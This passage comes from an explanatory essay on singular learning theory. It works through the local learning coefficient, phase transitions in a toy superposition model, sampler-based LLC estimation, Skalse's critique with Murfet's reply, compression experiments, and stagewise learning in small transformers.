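With $\delta\lambda = 10$ and $\delta L = 0.01$, the ratio is 1,000 and $n^*$ is about 9,100. At 5,000 examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 50 relative to A, but its higher LLC raises it by 85, so the posterior favours A. At 20,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 200 and the higher LLC raises it by 99, so the posterior favours B.

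The switch is fairly sudden. Here, the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B over about 1,000 training examples. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition. It happens as the number of examples grows, not as training continues on the same examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore treats which solution the posterior favours and when SGD reaches it as separate questions.

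### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network receives six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time. It compresses them into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. At several important solutions, the arrows' tips form a regular polygon.

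The hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.04819, while the pentagon represents only five and has a loss of 0.06874. The network has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. At the hexagon, rotating the whole figure is the only small change that leaves the loss the same, so the LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss. This adds three free directions, so the LLC is 14/2, or 7.

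The difference in LLC is 1.5 and the difference in loss is 0.02055. These two numbers alone give a critical sample size of about 445. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, a standard normal distribution over the weights. The hexagon's weights are larger, so the prior density there is about a sixteenth of its value at the pentagon. This raises the predicted critical sample size to 601.

Chen and colleagues checked the formula by sampling from the posterior with a standard algorithm, using ten data sets at each sample size. The samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence for the formula in this model, but only with the prior included. Below 400 examples, they could no longer classify the samples reliably, and they caution against reading much into any agreement there.

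### Where the chosen prior enters

The prior over weights affects only the bounded terms, provided its density at $w^*$ is above zero. It does not affect the LLC, which depends only on the loss geometry. If the prior density is 16 times as high at one solution as at another, the prior contributes a factor of 16 however large $n$ becomes, while the geometry contributes a factor of $n^{\delta\lambda}$, which eventually dominates.

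But "eventually" can mean hundreds of millions of examples. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and their LLCs differ by 1/2. With 10,000 examples, the geometry favours the lower-LLC solution by a factor of 100. If the sum of that solution's squared weights is higher by 20, a standard normal prior favours the higher-LLC solution by a factor of about 22,000. It would take about 485 million examples for the geometry to offset the prior.

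### Estimating the LLC

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is impractical. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when they let the weights wander around a checkpoint. They draw weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull towards $w^*$, which keeps the samples local. The factor $\beta$ weakens the influence of the data. Watanabe had shown that at this value of $\beta$ the average of $nL_n$ matches the free energy in its two leading terms. Subtracting the loss at the centre and rescaling gives the estimate

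$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the loss is $w^2$ and the pull is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve and their average excess loss is 0.00046. Multiplying by 1,086 gives 1/2, the correct LLC. For $w^4$, the average excess loss is 0.00023, which gives 1/4.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from $w^*$, each step changes the weights by

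$$\Delta w = \frac{s}{2}\left(-n\beta\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right) + \text{noise},$$

where $s$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch, and the noise is normal with variance $s$. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss while the noise keeps them moving. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

**Step size** is the setting that matters most, according to Lau and colleagues. We can calculate its effect for the loss $w^2$ with $n\beta = 1{,}086$, exact gradients and no pull. A step size of 0.0001 gives a long-run estimate of 0.53, and 0.001 gives 1.09. At 0.002 the weights diverge. A step size of 0.000001 would eventually be accurate, but after 100 steps the samples have spread so little that the estimate is only about 0.1.

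*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which adapts the LLC to agents, also warns that a constant step size probably leaves some bias however long the sampler runs. Trying many step sizes can identify a stable range, but *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) says this does not prove that a sampler has converged in a neural network.

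**Localisation** must let the samples cover the minimum of interest without reaching its neighbours, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. If $\gamma$ is too small, the sampler may move to a region with a lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. If it is too large, the pull outweighs the effect of the geometry on the samples. In the $w^2$ example, $\gamma = 1$ leaves the estimate at 0.50, but $\gamma = 1{,}000$ lowers it to 0.34. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their estimator recovers the true LLC for suitable values of $\gamma$, but they have not proved which values are suitable.

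### Checking the estimates

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn, so they can compute only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices give the same function. Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for their learning coefficient, the lowest LLC among all the best solutions. The estimates closely followed this formula in networks with up to 100 million weights, including when SGD had found the solution.

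Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in this test. Lau and colleagues estimated LLCs at randomly chosen solutions, where the true LLC could be higher than the minimum given by Aoyagi's formula. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed solutions with known LLCs. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and more typical solutions in networks with up to about 10,000.

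SGLD was accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant share of its runs at those step sizes diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and ranked solutions more reliably, but it tended to overestimate the LLC at typical solutions.

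They also compared the samplers on parts of a small language model, where nobody knows the true LLC. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright. SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of error.

No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how quickly the gradient grows far from a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed the usual limits, because their loss is a polynomial of too high a degree.

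Success on deep linear networks also does not show that the estimator works in large networks where the loss is flatter than quadratic near a solution. In deep linear networks, the LLC always equals half the difference between the dimension of the weight space and the dimension of the set of solutions. For other models, this is only an upper limit. For example, the loss $w^4$ with a single weight $w$ has one solution, so the limit is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4.

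*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial loss with two weights. The algorithm plots each term's exponents as a point and draws a boundary below and to the left of the points. If the diagonal meets this boundary at $(\delta, \delta)$, the LLC is $1/\delta$.

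For $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The diagonal crosses the line between them at 4/3, so the LLC is the reciprocal, 3/4. Some losses need a change of variables first. The loss $(w_1 - w_2)^2$ appears to have an LLC of 1, but substituting $u = w_1 - w_2$ turns it into $u^2$, which gives the correct value of 1/2. The algorithm always finds a suitable change of variables in a finite number of steps. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose using its results to calibrate samplers, although models with two weights are very small.

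Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. A network with $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ hidden units has $K(d+p)$ weights. Each unit has one redundant direction, because we can scale up its incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights to compensate. If the network is not too wide, the LLC at a typical solution is therefore $K(d+p-1)/2$. With 10 inputs, 5 outputs and 3 hidden units, this is 21, while half the number of weights is 22.5. Solutions that effectively use fewer units can have lower values.

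*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers a wider range of activation functions but gives only upper bounds. For example, a network with one input, one output and two tanh hidden units has four weights, and half that count is 2. If the correct function is zero, the bound when all the weights are zero is 2/3, which matches the known exact value. With two or more inputs, the bound can exceed the true LLC. An estimate above the bound must be too high, but an estimate below it could still be wrong.

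### What one number can tell us

The LLC is most informative when two solutions fit equally well. With 10,000 examples and LLCs of 20 and 21, the geometry favours the solution with the lower LLC by about 10,000 to 1.

Lau and colleagues found differences of this kind in image classifiers. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Most runs reached a training loss near zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum generally went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the LLC's ability to distinguish models with similar training losses. But the true LLCs of these classifiers are unknown, so only comparisons between runs with the same sampler settings are meaningful.

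A set of LLC estimates is still far from a full ranking of hypotheses. Each estimate describes the region around one checkpoint, so it gives no information about solutions that training never reached. Many separate regions may also compute the same function. For example, we can reorder ten hidden units in about 3.6 million ways without changing what the network computes. A function's posterior weight is the total over all the regions that compute it.

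The LLC also depends on the data distribution. For example, the model $f(x) = ax_1 + bx_2$ with squared error has an LLC of 1 if both inputs vary independently. If $x_2$ is always zero in the data, $b$ has no effect on the loss and the LLC is 1/2, even though the model and the prior over its weights are the same. A low LLC may therefore mean that the data left some weights unconstrained, so we can't treat it as a prior weight that would carry over to another data set.

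### When the theory applies

The theory assumes that the loss is analytic and that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. ReLU networks can violate the first assumption because ReLU has a corner at zero. In the polygon model, the loss is analytic at the pentagon and hexagon but not at the four-sided solutions.

The theory also assumes that the best solutions in a region all make the same predictions. This holds automatically if the network can exactly represent the process that generated the data, as in experiments where that process is another network of the same design. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

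The free energy formula describes the limit of large $n$, and it does not specify how large $n$ must be for the formula to be accurate. Chen and colleagues found good agreement using several hundred examples and a model with 18 parameters, but this does not establish how many examples a network with millions of weights would need.

Finally, $w^*$ should be a local minimum. Checkpoints from the middle of training often are not, which makes LLC curves over training harder to interpret. If the loss still slopes downward at $w^*$, the sampler can move to points with lower loss and return a negative estimate. Unsuitable sampler settings can also produce negative estimates at very degenerate solutions. This happened for some four-sided solutions in the polygon model, although Chen and colleagues report that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

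*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks. It can define the region by how far the network's output probabilities move from those at the checkpoint, so it doesn't need a minimum and works even where the loss is still falling. The result depends on how large a change in the outputs we allow, whereas the LLC avoids this choice by taking the limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

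## Does a low local learning coefficient mean a simple function?

A low local learning coefficient (LLC) does not always mean a simple function. The LLC depends on how a model encodes a function in its weights, and we can build a model in which the more complicated of two functions has the lower LLC. In neural networks, a low LLC probably does tend to go with simpler functions, but singular learning theory alone does not imply this.

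### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse made this objection in 2023, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse argues that we need to know a learner's inductive bias to predict how it generalises. For a Bayesian learner with adjustable weights, the bias comes from the prior over the weights and from the parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map. They apply equally to models that favour simple functions and models that favour complicated ones, so they cannot explain why neural networks favour simple ones.

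The theory guarantees a low expected error, but Skalse calls this a sleight of hand because the guarantee is relative to the learner's own prior. It is useful only if real problems resemble those that are likely under that prior. Skalse's own explanation, which is also the one behind the random-weight experiments, is that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and SGD behaves roughly like random sampling of weights that fit the data. We could repair the theory by assuming that regions with a low LLC compute simple functions. Skalse thinks this assumption is likely to be true, but says it would make the rest of the theory unnecessary.

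The argument is sound for the theorems but weaker for measurements. The loss depends on the parameter-function map, so an LLC estimated from a real network carries information about that network's map, at least near one solution. But we cannot assign an LLC to a function on its own. Skalse calls that a type error, since the same function can have a high LLC in one architecture and a low one in another.

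### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet answered in the discussion below the post that Kolmogorov complexity measures the bits needed to specify a program from scratch, while the LLC measures the bits needed to refine a weight setting that is already almost right. If we know a setting whose excess loss is below $1/n$, the LLC determines how many more bits we need to find one below $1/(n+1)$. The total size of the region around a solution affects only the bounded terms of the free energy. So one can imagine a model in which refinement takes more bits near the zero function than near $x^2$, even though zero is the simpler function.

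Murfet then distinguished two questions: how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, given that the classical formula includes a penalty for every weight, and why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise on the data people care about. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering the first question, provided that the large-sample limit is relevant in practice, that Bayesian error resembles the test error of networks trained by SGD, and that some technical conditions hold. Murfet said that existing results were far from answering the second.

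The theory does restate the second puzzle. If we draw one weight setting from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is approximately

$$G(n) = L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$. We can get a sense of scale from the digit classifier with 1.86 million weights and an estimated LLC of about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, $\lambda/n$ is about 0.017. If the minimum were bowl-shaped, it would be 15.5, and guessing among ten digits at random gives a loss of only 2.3.

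Skalse replied that Murfet's account of the second puzzle was "basically exactly" the criticism, and accepted that the restatement was relevant and not trivial. They found no technical claim they disagreed on. Murfet conceded that some readers of introductory posts came to believe that the theory explained why neural networks generalise. Both expected the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions. They still differed on priorities, since Skalse thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get closer to an answer. Murfet also saw a wider gap between SGD and Bayesian learning than Skalse did.

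### Two polynomial models

Skalse's main example was a Bayesian learner with 15 weights:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The only training point is (1, 1), which the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit. According to the post, $x^4$ has the lowest LLC because the other weights can vary so freely. For example, the constant term stays at zero whenever any of its five weights is zero.

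This isn't correct. At $x = 1$ every power of $x$ equals 1, so the loss is $(S-1)^2$, where $S$ is the sum of the five coefficients. The weight $\theta_1$ appears in that sum as a separate term, so we can replace it with $u = S - 1$ as a coordinate. The loss is then $u^2$, which doesn't depend on the other 14 weights. Every exact fit therefore has an LLC of 1/2, including $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = x^4$. The same argument applies to the version of the formula quoted in the post's comments, where $\theta_1$ is the constant term.

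More data would not make the claim true. With five or more different inputs, only one polynomial fits, and each of its five coefficients contributes 1/2 to the LLC whether or not the coefficient is zero. So the LLC is 5/2 whichever polynomial is correct. Only the multiplicity varies; it is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant function.

Yet the learner does have the bias that Skalse described. If we draw the weights from a standard normal distribution, the product of five weights falls within 0.1 of zero about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a single weight. Random weights therefore tend to give polynomials with a sizeable $x^4$ term and almost no constant term. This preference shows up in the initialisation prior but not in the LLC.

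A different model does what Skalse wanted. Take the inputs 0 and 1, with labels equal to the inputs, and let

$$f(x) = (1-w)x + wx^4 + s(1-w)^2x.$$

At $x = 0$ the output is 0, which is correct. At $x = 1$ it is $(1-w) + w + s(1-w)^2 = 1 + s(1-w)^2$, so the squared error is

$$s^2(1-w)^4.$$

Setting $w = s = 0$ gives $f(x) = x$. Near that point $(1-w)^4$ is close to 1 and the loss behaves like $s^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. Setting $w = 1$ gives $f(x) = x^4$ for any $s$. There $(1-w)^4$ goes to zero, and the LLC is 1/4.

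A Bayesian learner with enough data therefore prefers $x^4$ to $x$. We can check this by comparing areas. Suppose we draw $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and $s$ uniformly between −1 and 1, and keep only the settings with a squared error below 0.0001. About 95% of them have $w$ above 1/2. With a cutoff of 0.00000001, 99.5% do.

Replacing $(1-w)^2$ with $w^2$ reverses the preference. Using $(1-w)^p$ with $p > 2$ instead lowers the LLC at $x^4$ to $1/(2p)$ and leaves the LLC at $x$ unchanged. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice, the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed constant, but no comparable result is known for the LLC.

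Both models are contrived, and one commenter on Skalse's post argued that redundancy in neural networks favours simpler functions. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of connected straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so straighter functions leave more weights free to vary. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that it depends on how they encode functions.

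### Programs that correct their own errors

Even when the hypotheses are explicit programs, the LLC does not simply count their symbols. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by looking up the rule table that serves as that machine's code.

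Codes are discrete, so they have no loss geometry. Murfet and Troiani made them continuous by giving each entry in the table a probability of being misread. The universal machine draws a new sample each time it reads an entry. An ordinary program is then a corner of this continuous space, where every error probability is zero. They also assumed a little noise in the observed outputs, which makes the excess loss behave like the squared probability of a wrong answer.

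Suppose a program reads an entry once and gives a wrong answer if it misreads the entry. If the probability of a misreading is $w$, the loss behaves like $w^2$ and the LLC is 1/2. Now suppose the program reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote. It gives a wrong answer only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability $3w^2 - 2w^3$. The loss then behaves like $9w^4$, so the LLC falls to 1/4.

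More generally, choose a set of $d_J$ possible misreadings and rule out all others. If a program still gives the right answer after any $C$ of the allowed errors, then its LLC in this restricted model satisfies

$$\lambda_J \leq \frac{d_J}{2(C+1)}.$$

A longer program can therefore have a lower LLC than a shorter one that computes the same function. Suppose the short program has ten entries with one possible misreading each, and any misreading can make the answer wrong. Its LLC is 5. A longer version adds four entries that let it correct any single error in the original ten. The original entries now contribute at most 10/4, or 2.5. Errors in the new entries are not corrected, and these entries contribute at most 1/2 each, so the total is at most 4.5.

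The benefit of error correction depends on how much extra code it requires and whether that code can also fail. Murfet and Troiani note that no later step can correct an error in the final write, so some errors always remain. They therefore claim the bound only for the restricted model.

They analyzed a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. There are 30 possible misreadings, and 24 of them never change the answer when they occur alone. The LLC restricted to these 24 is at most 6, half the limit of 12 that their number alone would give. The other six add at most 1/2 each, so the LLC of the full model is at most 9, compared with a general limit of 15.

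These results also depend on the encoding. If the universal machine used a lookup table to skip part of a program, that part's structure would no longer affect the geometry. The results also concern Bayesian learning of Turing machines, so they do not show that training a neural network favors error correction. But they show that a Bayesian learner can assign a higher posterior probability to one implementation of a function than to another.

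### Description length and compression

The LLC does measure description length if we describe a hypothesis by giving its weights only as precisely as necessary. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved this for a two-part code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A sender and a receiver both know the architecture. The sender first transmits a hypothesis, then the data in a code that is efficient if the hypothesis is right. Urdshals and colleagues measure how much longer the full message is than one using a code based on the true distribution.

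The sender gives a hypothesis a code of length

$$\log \frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{\text{volume of settings that nearly give the hypothesis}}.$$

With $n$ examples, "nearly" means an error of about $1/n$, since the data do not justify more precision. If the model contains the true distribution, the extra length is $\lambda \log n$ plus smaller terms, the same penalty as in the free energy formula.

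For the digit classifier with an LLC of about 1,000, the main term is roughly 2 kilobytes at 60,000 examples. The classical formula, which uses half the number of weights instead of the LLC, gives about 1.8 megabytes. Error correction also shortens this code, because the sender can specify the protected entries less precisely.

The volume formula also limits how complicated a function with a low LLC can be. As with random weights, a simple architecture can't give a lot of volume to a very complicated function. But the limit is loose. In the model with $x$ and $x^4$, the difference of 1/4 in the LLC amounts to 5 bits at an error of one millionth, which is less than it takes to describe the model.

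Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether language models with lower LLC estimates are easier to compress. They used the Pythia models, a public family with saved checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and over a wide range of checkpoints, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation within each model.

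The fit is closer than one might expect from such uncertain estimates, but it is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The LLC estimates and the number of values required both mostly rose during training, so any other quantity that grew steadily might have fitted about as well. The linear fits also exclude some checkpoints.

The theory predicts a somewhat different relationship too. In an informal argument, Urdshals and colleagues derive that the number of bits per weight should be about

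$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\epsilon$ is the permitted rise in loss. This makes the logarithm of the number of values proportional to the LLC, whereas the experiment found a straight line for the number itself. Over a narrow range the two are hard to tell apart. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, which isn't enough even to choose between two values. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship and not its predicted size.

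Other forms of compression gave less regular results. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in the largest model's training. When they removed attention heads, which move information between words, the loss changed so erratically that they did not compare it with the LLC.

### Where the two measures disagree

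*My impression of singular learning theory* proposes a simpler version of the theory for weights of finite precision. This version measures a function's complexity by how few weight settings compute it, which amounts to using the initialisation prior. A commenter objected that this identifies the likely functions, while singular learning theory identifies the likely weights. The commenter's example was again the toy network $f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2x$. When the correct function is zero, singular learning theory favours the neighbourhood of (0, 0) over that of (0, 1).

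One answer is that the difference disappears if we group nearly identical functions together. Suppose we draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and treat any slope smaller than 0.0001 as zero. The square where both weights are within 0.1 of zero covers 1% of the area but holds about 55% of the settings whose slope counts as zero. So counting settings also favours those near (0, 0). In this example the preference doesn't affect the network's predictions, because all these settings give practically the same function. It matters when the settings that fit best compute different functions, like $x$ and $x^4$.

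Both approaches therefore measure volume in weight space. The initialisation prior at a given precision includes the constant $c$ in the volume formula $c\,\epsilon^\lambda$. The LLC is only the exponent $\lambda$, which determines the ranking by volume only when $\epsilon$ is small enough.

Suppose solution A has an LLC of 21 and solution B has an LLC of 20, but A's constant is a million times larger. At a precision of 1/10,000, A has 100 times as much volume as B, but at 1/100,000,000, B has 100 times as much as A. So with a few thousand examples, a Bayesian learner would tend to choose A, despite its higher LLC.

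In a network with millions of weights, the constants could differ by much more than this. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the errors of the large-sample formula at finite data may grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. The formula also requires flat directions to be exactly flat. The loss $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2, but until $n$ approaches 100 million, a learner would behave much as if the LLC were 1/4.

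The LLC can't rank the Boolean functions in the random-weight experiments if the loss is the number of wrong labels. Each function that the network can produce occupies a region of parameter space with nonzero volume, so the volume within the permitted error stops shrinking once that error is less than one label. The LLC is the exponent that describes this shrinking, so it is zero for every function, and we can distinguish the functions only by the volumes of their regions.

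The model with $x$ and $x^4$ shows that the two measures can predict different functions. Suppose we draw $w$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, instead of uniformly. The LLCs are still 1/2 at $x$ and 1/4 at $x^4$, so the learner still selects $x^4$ as the number of examples $n$ goes to infinity. But the prior density at $w = 1$ is now $e^{-50}$ times the density at $w = 0$, and the advantage $x^4$ gets from its lower LLC grows only as $n^{1/4}$. The learner would need about $10^{87}$ examples to switch from $x$ to $x^4$.

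## What does the order in which a network learns things show?

The order in which a network learns things mostly shows which patterns reduce the loss fastest under a particular training procedure. If a network learns pattern A before pattern B, it may be biased towards A. But A may also be more common or stronger in the data, or the optimiser and the starting weights may have made A faster to learn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor at a time and retrain the network.

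In models that are linear in their weights, we can infer the prior's preferences exactly from the order of learning, because learning speeds are proportional to prior variances. This proportionality does not hold in deeper models.

### One component at a time

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a model that they could solve exactly. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient is a power of a single weight, $\sigma_i = w_i^N$, where $N$ plays the role of depth. All the weights start at the same small positive value. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, each coefficient approaches its target $\sigma_i^*$ at the rate

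$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \sigma_i^{2-2/N}\,(\sigma_i^* - \sigma_i).$$

If $N = 1$, the first factor is 1, and every coefficient covers the same share of the distance to its target in the same time. If $N = 2$, the rate also depends on the coefficient's current size, so each coefficient grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off near its target.

Suppose $N = 2$, the targets are 4 and 1, and both coefficients start at 0.001. When the first coefficient reaches 99% of its target, the second has reached only 2.4% of its own. Yet the model has no bias toward either coefficient, because it treats them identically, and swapping the targets reverses the order.

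The starting values matter too. If both coefficients start at 0.5, the second has reached 84% of its target when the first reaches 99%. Depth changes how small the starting values must be for the model to learn the coefficients one at a time. If the targets are 1.1 and 1 and $N = 2$, the starting value must be below about $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$ for the first coefficient to pass 90% of its target before the second passes 10%. In the limit of large $N$, anything below about 0.007 is enough. Gissin and colleagues proved that the singular values of some deep linear networks follow the same equation. These values measure the strengths of the separate input-output patterns the network has learned.

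The order in which a network learns patterns becomes a preference between them when learning one pattern removes the error that would have driven the network to learn another. In the earlier example with a single training input (1, 2) and label 2, if $N = 2$ and both coefficients start at 0.0001, the second coefficient grows to nearly 1 while the first reaches only about 0.01. The model then fits the example and training stops, so the final function depends on which coefficient grew faster. When the data determine both coefficients, the model eventually learns both, and the order does not affect the final function.

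### Plateaus from the data and from the starting weights

Learning one component at a time often makes the loss curve look like a staircase. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) traces the flat stretches to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so training slows down.

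One measure of a function's simplicity is the number of units that an architecture needs to compute it. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. If we train a one-unit network as far as it will go and then add a second unit with all its weights at zero, the gradient is still zero in many architectures. The one-unit solution is therefore a stationary point of the wider network, and usually a saddle. Similarly, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. In the staircase pattern, training leaves one saddle, brings one or a few more units into use, and slows down again near the next saddle.

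Two different mechanisms can keep the extra units waiting. In two-layer linear networks the cause is the data. Near a small initialisation, the weights in every unit grow like $e^{st}$ along a pattern of strength $s$, so the strongest pattern soon dominates. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the cause is the initialisation. A unit there grows roughly according to

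$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2.$$

If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the second is still at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. Swapping the starting values makes the second unit grow first.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes by giving all the patterns in the data equal strength. In linear networks, every plateau except the initial one disappeared. In simplified attention, the plateaus became shorter but remained, since the starting weights still differed. Adding attention heads shortened them further because it brought the largest starting values closer together. Widening the linear network had little effect. A plateau between two patterns is therefore weak evidence that the network is biased toward one over the other.

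Large random starting weights usually remove the staircase, and networks with tanh units probably lack it in general. The theoretical analysis of the dynamics is partly heuristic and applies to two-layer networks, although simulations of some deeper networks show similar stages.

### Stages in two transformers

For transformers trained on realistic data, nobody can list the saddles in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for stages in the local learning coefficient (LLC). They estimated it at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and measured its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked the end of a stage wherever the slope came close to zero.

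They studied two models. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The second was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that performed linear regression. Each input listed pairs $(x, y)$ generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The rule changed between inputs, so the model had to infer it from the listed pairs, which is called in-context learning.

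| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Predicts common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
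| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero whatever the listed pairs |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Infers the rule from the listed pairs |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; some weights collapse |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
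| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In the first language stage, the model learned bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. By the end of that stage, its predictions were within 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) of the best possible from the current token alone. In the second stage, it began to use the positions of tokens. When Hoogland and colleagues set the position information to zero, the loss rose, which it had not done in the first stage.

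An induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, formed in the third and fourth stages. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the circuit predicts "Potter". A previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before each position. An induction head in the second layer then finds positions right after an earlier "Harry" and copies the token there.

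These heads had begun passing information to each other in the second stage, before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed. So the point in training at which the model "learned" induction depends on what we measure.

Over half of the language model's total fall in loss came in its first 900 steps. The regression model first learned to predict zero, which reduced its loss by only 0.32, and then learned to use the pairs, which reduced it by 2.21. Zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the pairs, and it is presumably easier to learn. So the order in which a network learns patterns can't depend only on how much each one reduces the loss.

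Independent runs produced similar stages. The stages correlate with behaviours, but Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether changes in the loss geometry cause the changes in behaviour. They also estimated the LLC at checkpoints that were probably not minima. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, calls this a slight sleight of hand and adopts the working hypothesis that the model is at a stationary point for some part of the data.

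### When the LLC falls

The LLC fell during parts of training in both models, whereas it should rise throughout if networks simply moved from simple solutions to complicated ones. In the regression model it fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1, which reversed about a third of its earlier rise. It fell much less in the language model's third stage.

During the two regression stages, many of the weights in the model's final normalisation layer, which rescales internal signals, went to zero. The model's predictions then depended on only a handful of internal dimensions, so many other weights could vary without affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall. The blog post loosely describes such stages as compression, in which a model discards information while performing as well as before, but says that the fall in the language model "remains mysterious".

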